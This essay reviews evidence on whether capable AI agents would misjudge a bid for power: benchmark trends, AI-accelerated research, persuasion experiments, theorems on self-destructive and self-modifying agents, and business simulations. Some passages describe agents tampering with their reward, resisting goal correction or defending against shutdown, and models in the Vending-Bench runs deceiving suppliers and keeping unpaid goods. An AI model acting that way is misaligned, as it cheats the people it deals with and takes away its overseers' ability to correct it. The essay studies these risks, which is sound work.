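A much smaller improvement in the underlying skills can produce a rise this steep. Suppose a project has ten steps and any mistake ruins the result. The formula Barak and Edelman used for delayed rewards then implies that an agent scoring 2.5% gets each step right about 69% of the time, and one scoring 41.3% about 92%. The second agent would be about a third more reliable at each step but more than sixteen times as likely to finish the job. Real projects vary in length, and people can correct some mistakes, but the same arithmetic helps explain how systems can go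 from nearly useless for whole jobs to useful within a year.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is still harder for AI agents than benchmarks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's standard of succeeding half the time, the agents' horizon on this work was a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. That ratio is very rough, because the two measurements cover different models and tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that the gap between performance on real work and forecasts based on benchmarks is growing.

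Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

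### Faster research

An intelligence explosion would require AI to speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether this was happening at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

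The staff may have overestimated their productivity in the informal polls and interviews. But 12 and 1.9 could both be right, because by Amdahl's law, doing about half the work twelve times faster would roughly double the overall pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of this. The 1.9 figure also measures test scores, so it shows ability growing faster but doesn't measure effects outside the company.

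The acceleration surprised many specialists. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A doubled pace is closer to what Yudkowsky called a combustion than to an explosion, although METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

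Evidence from other research has quickly gone out of date. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined scientific papers in June and found little sign that AI had made science more productive. Papers didn't contain more results, theorems had no fewer errors, and researchers were publishing more papers, mainly because they worked in larger teams. METR concluded in August that discovery had sped up somewhat in mathematics but not dramatically in optimisation, the search for more efficient methods. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September. Other sciences may not speed up in the same way, because mathematics needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answers.

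### Influence over people

An AI that could talk people into anything would need few other resources. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. They then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

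Talking to an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a short message written by one. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in training computing power added only about 1.6 points on the scale. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

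If each tenfold increase in computing power continued to add 1.6 points, a thousandfold increase would add about 5, which is a small gain. However, computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence, and a much better persuader might use a method that none of these models tried. In the experiments, choosing the right approach helped more than using a bigger model.

The experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is, because participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter can close the chat. Participants also only had to state an opinion, so the experiments don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. But an AI that people consult every day for years would have many more chances to influence them than in one short conversation.

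### What each side expected

Yudkowsky and Alexander expected machines to pass quickly through the range between ordinary people and geniuses, and in mathematics they were right. Others were much too cautious about how fast AI would progress in the field. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

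Yudkowsky said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. His side has more trouble explaining the failures of the same generation of systems. In the month of the proof, the best AI agent still fell short of human professionals on most freelance projects. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that abilities can be uneven, but their comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggests a general advantage, since humans who can do algebra can also plan a wedding. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated the danger of badly chosen goals with an imagined AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The real proof required far less power, though his thought experiment shouldn't count as a failed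 forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to change the economy slowly, and the figures on software releases support them. Barak and Edelman had predicted that AI would become better than humans at hacking and at parts of science, so the recent results in those fields don't contradict their argument. The Remote Labor Index is harder for sceptics to explain. If whole projects mostly depend on context and experience that AI lacks, its score shouldn't have risen so far in thirteen months. The hacking result also came sooner than the institute that ran the test expected. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

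If the self-destruction objection is right, AI systems should be brilliant at some things and foolish at others, and today's are. But none of these tests involved a bid for power, so we can't tell from them whether a machine would misjudge one. Real failures have already alarmed some people. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. The incidents were warning shots under the looser definition, but they didn't lead to agreement on what to do.

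### Why stronger systems could be different

Both main positions predict a gap between ability and effects today. If power depends mainly on institutions and other people's cooperation, the gap should last. If present systems are not good enough yet, it should close as they improve, possibly suddenly. Suppose AI writes code almost instantly but people still review it. The reviewers set the pace, so making the AI better at writing code makes little difference. Once a system can also review code reliably, the whole process speeds up at once. Nobody could have predicted the size of that change from the years when people did the reviewing.

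Some of the best tests can no longer measure progress. If a model scores 97.6% on a mathematics test, its successor can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is at mathematics. A lead in proving theorems also doesn't show how much room for improvement there is in strategy or persuasion.

In these tests, people also gave the systems what they needed to act. The security institute connected the models to the network they attacked, freelance clients had already decided what they wanted, and Anthropic supplied the computers for the Riemann proof. Today's results therefore show much more about what AI can do with people's help than about what it could do if people opposed it.

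Software may give an early sign of which explanation is right. If releases catch up with the amount of code once AI can choose features, review changes and test products, the shortage was mostly of intelligence. If they still lag, the limit is more likely something better thinking doesn't supply, such as customers' attention or the legal right to approve a product.

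## Mathematical results on agents that damage themselves

No one has yet observed a highly capable machine ruining itself, but mathematicians have proved theorems about idealised agents that do. The theorems cover two of the dangers raised in the self-destruction objection, fatal experiments and harmful self-alteration, as well as agents that are indifferent to their own survival.

The theorems share a basic model. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, usually between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 90% as much as the same reward one step earlier. An agent that got the full reward of 1 at every step would have a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

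### Exploring until something goes wrong

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to try things to find out what works. Most research on reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They allowed any environment that a computer program could describe, including ones with traps that no agent can escape.

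The results concern asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as any agent could from their position in every environment considered. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal.

The theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do in its real environment brings nearly maximal rewards for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any event we can define will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

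The proof is easier to follow with an example. Suppose that a button has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent presses it. The agent has pressed it 500 times and nothing has happened. A program could describe an environment that has been exactly the same so far, but in which the 501st press brings the maximum reward for ever. If the agent stopped now, it would fall short of the best possible result in that environment for ever, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to press again. The same reasoning applies after 501 presses, or any other number, so the agent never stops for good. Its chance of surviving n presses is

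$$0.999^n$$

This is about 61% for 500 presses and 0.7% for 5,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already got nearly the maximum reward could ignore the button and lose almost nothing. However, Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time would be destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption.

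The argument also applies beyond buttons. In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will eventually carry out every plan that a program could describe, for any number of steps. If it kept getting opportunities to start a war it couldn't win, it would eventually start one. It would do so because its guarantee requires it, not through an error of judgement in the usual sense.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, can also leave a risky action untried. It considers every environment that a program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and explores only when exploring has the highest expected reward.

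Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified AIXI that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives nothing at first but may start to give 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a 25% chance to the second action giving 1 straight away, so the action is worth trying. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1%, and the agent does better to stop trying it.

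Whether AIXI stops in time depends on the beliefs it starts with. Its measure of simplicity, like the one in Legg and Hutter's formula, depends on the choice of computer. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### Asking a mentor

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to a choice between two actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low rewards. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell which is which, however intelligent it is. An agent can be sure of doing well only if it can undo its mistakes, knows something in advance or gets help.

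Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploring to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot. When it keeps control, it takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but people have to trust it not to do anything disastrous.

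Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It scored better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, so it could still destroy itself by walking into a trap while pursuing a reward, if it had drawn the wrong conclusion from experience.

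Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can also judge how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. It acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. They proved that its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor falls towards zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. This holds even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Plaut considered an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. If every situation is very unfamiliar, this agent has no safe way to find out when acting is worthwhile.

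Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, designed an agent that avoids anything new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose. If the agent thinks there is a probability p of getting −L for ever, the average reward it can expect is at most

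$$(1-p) - Lp = 1 - (L+1)p$$

If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of disaster lowers this to about −1, and the agent then hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that, for a large enough L, the agent will never cause an event that has a short description unless a mentor has caused it before. They acknowledge that nobody could compute this agent's decisions exactly, and that it avoids good new events as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor that lacks its caution.

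These methods suit tasks such as surgery and driving, where an experienced person can take over. They are much less useful to an agent that wants to seize power, because it would have no experienced mentor to ask. An agent like Ebtekar and Cohen's probably wouldn't try to seize power. One that did try would be exploring without a mentor and might not survive a mistake.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

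In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can change their own software. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and decides how it will behave, or what goal it will have, at the next step.

In their example, a very intelligent program plays chess by typing its moves, and its goal is to earn rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace this goal with one that any situation satisfies completely. Whether it types that command depends on how it evaluates the future.

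- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. It types the command, because it will then be fully satisfied whatever happens on the board.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now. It sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident.
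- A "realistic" agent also judges the future by its present goal, but takes account of how its changed self would behave. It doesn't type the command, because a player who is satisfied with any result will win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent never changes itself in a way that makes it worse at achieving its original goal. If a possible successor would play badly in some position the agent might reach, the agent would expect fewer wins from that successor than from staying as it is, so it would reject the change. Each successor reasons the same way about the next.

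The proof assumes that the agent always chooses the best action and knows exactly what each change to itself would do. A realistic agent could still cheat in other ways, for example by tampering with the program that reports the score. It would resist its designers' attempts to correct its goal. It might even change itself to stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected reward. That would protect it from fatal experiments, but it might never discover that its beliefs were wrong.

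### Which errors compound

Real agents don't always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Everitt and colleagues' result if the agent is slightly imperfect. They first considered an agent whose choices cost it at most ε of the total reward it could have expected at the start. If γ is the discount factor, the expected loss of future reward, as measured at step t, can be as large as

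$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the most any agent could lose. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9, which makes that maximum 10, and sets each kind of error at 0.01. The figures come from Tětek and colleagues' worst-case formulas.

| Kind of error | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
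| Choices that cost up to 0.01 in total, as judged at the start | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Goals that misjudge each step's reward by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs that are wrong by up to one percentage point | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Poor choices are at first the least harmful kind of error, but they eventually make the agent lose everything, because it gives little weight to the distant future. At step 1, it values everything from step 67 onwards at less than 0.01, so it might choose a successor that will act perfectly for 66 steps and then fail completely, and count this as a tiny loss.

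Errors in goals and beliefs don't compound in this way, and neither does being too impatient. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs that always makes the best choice it can, given those beliefs, has no reason to pick a successor that would choose less well. It may keep losing reward to its mistakes, but changing itself doesn't make them worse.

A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent making the same error in choosing actions would take about 900 steps to lose everything. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that not every such agent would do this badly. In their model, the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and nobody corrects it. They doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would necessarily help the agent, because it could make the same kind of error when thinking about that imperfection.

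The self-destruction objection is mainly about agents that misjudge their chances. According to these results, such an error of belief wouldn't grow as the agent rewrote itself, but a large error can be ruinous without growing. If an agent puts its chance of success at 80% when it is really 30%, an error of 50 percentage points, the formula behind the table's last row allows a loss of about 16. That is more than the agent has to lose, so the theorem gives it no protection.

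### Agents that seek death

The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing observations at some point and there is no general way to identify these programs in advance. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. A dead agent collects no more rewards, so death has a value of exactly 0, even though no one assigns it that value.

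Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will seek it if they are always negative. This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which subtracting a constant from every reward changes an agent's choice. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action kills the agent half the time and gives a reward of 2 if it survives. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the values become −2 and −1/3. The agent now takes the risk, because death has a value of 0 and every reward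 it can get by staying alive is negative.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough to find a way, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

They also proved that when AIXI doesn't know how dangerous its environment is, it becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives, whatever the real danger. This happens because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that each step has a 10% chance of killing it or that there is no danger. After surviving 50 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous possibility at only about 0.5%. If that possibility is the true one, the next step still has a 10% chance of killing it, even though it has reasoned correctly from what it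 has seen.

This kind of misjudgement is more relevant to the self-destruction objection, because an agent that had survived several gambles might become too willing to take another. A real AI system could partly correct for this by studying what happened to other systems. An agent also doesn't become overconfident about dangers it avoids. If AIXI never jumps off a cliff, it can keep believing that the fall would kill it.

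Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. It might only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what will happen next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

### Would a superintelligence stop working?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that any superintelligence that people design will end up doing nothing. In the paper's example, a program gets 100 points for solving a sliding-block puzzle and loses one point per move. If the shortest solution takes two moves, the best score it can get by solving the puzzle is 98. But a program that could rewrite its scoring rule could give itself an infinite score without solving anything, and would then have no reason to do anything else. Menezes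 thinks designers couldn't prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition find a way around any protection they thought of.

Menezes expects systems that arise through evolution to behave differently, since those that stop trying to survive die out. A designed AI would be most dangerous while it was more intelligent than humans but not yet able to change its own goal. Protecting the goal better would therefore lengthen this period. An AI might also start an evolutionary process during it.

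The argument assumes that the program judges the rewrite by the new scoring rule, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent would. Under the original rule, the rewrite earns no points because it leaves the puzzle unsolved. A realistic agent, which judges by the original rule, would therefore not make the rewrite even if it were easy, so Menezes's conclusion holds only for some designs. Everitt and colleagues think, however, that agents built to maximise their reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning, would have a reason to rewrite their goals.

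An agent that rewrote its goal might stay active. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might care only about staying alive to enjoy its new rewards, which could make it very hard to stop. If it gave itself a reward of 1 per step, and death counted as 0, it would have a good reason to defend itself.

### How far real agents resemble these

No real agent has to do well in every environment that a program could describe. It can ignore the possibility that the 501st press of a button leads to paradise, and will probably lose nothing. The exploration theorem also sets no time limit. An agent that pressed the button once a century would have an even chance of surviving about 69,000 years.

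Prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents let children take risks that might break an arm but not a neck. By the time they grow up, children should know which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. An AI trained on human writing starts with a good deal of this knowledge, but it would still have to judge how far that knowledge applies to something nobody has done.

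The exploration theorem still applies to an agent with backups. Cohen and colleagues deliberately left "destruction" undefined, partly because an agent might survive as a copy on another machine. Their theorem covers any event, including the loss of every copy. Backups lower the chance that any one dangerous experiment causes that loss, but an agent that kept taking the same small risk would still lose all its copies eventually.

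The agent could avoid harm by making each experiment safer than the last. If the first has a 1% chance of destroying every copy, and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many experiments the agent carries out. If it faces no other dangers, its destruction becomes inaccessible in the theorem's sense, so it counts as "incapacitated" even if it can do everything it wants. Cohen and colleagues defend the word by arguing that a real-world agent would normally have to lose many abilities before it became unable to destroy itself. They note that psychiatric hospitals have to worry even about pens. But they accept that destruction could become inaccessible for other reasons, so the theorem doesn't show that a careful agent must come to harm.

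The results on self-modification also leave out a safeguard, which is to have an old version of the agent inspect each new one. If the inspector were always the original version, it could notice a gradual decline that no single change made obvious. But it would have to care about the distant future, or it might approve a successor that would fail at step 67.

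## Whether judgement improves as capability rises

An agent can often survive slightly wrong beliefs, so the self-destruction objection depends on a capable agent being badly wrong about something important. That would be unlikely if judgement improved along with every other ability. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether it does in people, and researchers now run similar tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

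### Intelligent people and one-sided reasoning

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the dangerous car was American and that Germany was considering a ban, and only about half supported that ban. Students with high scores on university admission tests were no less biased than the rest. In a 2007 study of more than 1,400 students, Stanovich and West compared groups that tend to favour different answers to factual questions, such as smokers and non-smokers on questions about smoking. Across eight such comparisons, they found very little evidence that more able students were less one-sided.

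Intelligence did help with some other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is obviously false. Stanovich and West argue that ability helps once people notice they need to override their first reaction. Each student in the car experiment saw only one version of the question, so nothing prompted them to check whether their answers were consistent.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found that more able people had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. People with a small blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Scopelliti and colleagues later found that the blind spot was independent of intelligence. Intelligence may therefore not make it worse, but neither study is evidence that it helps.

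The best-known claim that ability can make bias worse comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave about 1,100 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers answered correctly more often. Kahan and colleagues then presented the same figures as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people.

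Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed outcomes. In 2017 Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that politics biased people's answers, but did not find that it biased numerate people more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the figures, the numerate ones were more likely to choose the correct but unwelcome interpretation. Kahan and Ellen Peters responded with their own replication, which found the original effect. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. It is therefore doubtful that numerical ability makes people more biased, though there is more support for the weaker claim that it gives little protection against this kind of bias.

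In forecasting tournaments, by contrast, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that more intelligent forecasters were more accurate on average, and that a short course in reasoning about probabilities improved people's forecasts. These forecasters answered many questions and later learned how accurate they had been, whereas most people never find out that their political reasoning was one-sided.

### Brilliant scientists with absurd beliefs

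titotal gives examples of eminent scientists who believed foolish things. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel prize in chemistry, became a creationist late in life. Brian Josephson, a Nobel-winning physicist, believed that people could move objects with their minds. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, believed in ghosts.

These cases show that great ability and very poor judgement can occur in the same person. They don't show how often this happens, because titotal chose the scientists for their foolish beliefs and didn't count those who had none. titotal acknowledges this, and expects intelligence to go with more accurate beliefs on topics such as evolution and climate change. In a survey that titotal cites, 2% of American scientists were creationists, compared with about 31% of the American public. Scientists also differ from the public in education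 and religion, so we can't attribute the whole gap to intelligence. The scientists in titotal's cases weren't ruined by their foolish beliefs. Wallace's belief in ghosts did little harm to his biology, and an AI with an absurd belief might likewise never have to act on it.

### Models that predict their own success

An AI deciding whether to seize power would have to estimate its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this ability on ordinary programming work. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances on 1,140 short tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most tended to give higher chances to the tasks they went on to solve. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families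 showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It gained $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

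GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers after repeated failures, and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence had fallen only a little, and it did better mainly because it had become unwilling to take risks, so caution can partly make up for overconfidence. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their stated chances of success, so their losses came from wrong beliefs about those chances.

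The third experiment used 499 longer, multi-step tasks. After each step, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. Barkan and colleagues expected these estimates to become more accurate as the models learned more about the task, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. An agent that becomes more overconfident as it works might grow surer of a failing plan when it should abandon it.

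The errors can be very large. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) asked agents how likely it was that work they had just finished was correct. A Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. Prompting the agents to look for faults in their work reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

People are often overconfident too, and Barkan and colleagues had no human results on the same tasks. They cite earlier research in which language models judged their own answers to trivia questions about as well as people did, or better. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old. More recent evidence on a related skill is encouraging. OpenAI measures how often its models state falsehoods as facts. Fortune (2026) reports that it first gave rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for its successor, GPT-6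 Astra, then revised them to 9.4% and 2% within hours. OpenAI later changed the figures again, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the newer model did much better in both of these versions. Knowing which facts one has right is easier to test than knowing whether an unfamiliar plan will work.

### Running a business for a year

Business simulations test whether a model can keep making sensible decisions when the results arrive late. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine with $500 in starting cash and a fee of $2 a day. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices, none of which is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing.

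In its shortest run, Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and so couldn't restock the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closing down. When it found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it tried to report this to the FBI. Every model had some runs that went wrong, and few of those runs recovered. The failures didn't tend to begin when the models' working memory filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that poor memory was the cause.

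A later, harder version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table shows the average bank balance at the end of the year, with each company's models in order of release. The figures come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Company | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
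| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |

Before these models, Gemini 3 Pro had finished with just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, so whatever judgement the task requires has improved along with general ability. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may be chance, because Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way. Scores could still rise much further, since Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000.

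A model's general ability doesn't always predict its score on a benchmark. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on a test of running a vending machine business, although it was among the most capable models available. It correctly suspected throughout that it was being tested, and even recalled details of the paper that describes the benchmark. It was also right that suppliers might cheat it. But it bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a business that it believed was real.

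The simulation may also reward bad judgement. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real company that did this could lose its suppliers or end up in court.

A more complicated simulation produced worse results. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a software company with $1 million and no customers to run for 500 simulated days. The agents couldn't see how satisfied their customers were, and had to infer this from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. A mistake might not show up in the accounts for weeks. Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with, and a simple program that followed fixed rules beat them all. Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Fable 5 at first, but lost every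 customer by the middle of the simulation. The models didn't lack technical skill, since they wrote sophisticated code to forecast cancellations and cash. The results are consistent with Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI chief executives, though the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra.

Agents have also run real businesses. Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* gave one $1,000 to run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's real vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One offered customers credits on terms equivalent to a very bad loan. Andon Labs blamed the agents' weak long-term planning and general judgement, and their habit of pleasing customers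 at the expense of profit.

Part of the trouble may have been a lack of suitable tools. Anthropic thought this was partly why its own shopkeeping agent had struggled, and gave it better ones for tracking customers and stock. But better tools don't guarantee good business ideas. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up real businesses and run them. In December 2026 the 15 businesses listed had made 12 sales between them and had each lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it's too early to conclude much from these results, and losses of this size are easy to survive.

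### Choosing research worth doing

Researchers also need judgement to decide which projects deserve their time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI models could recognise good AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

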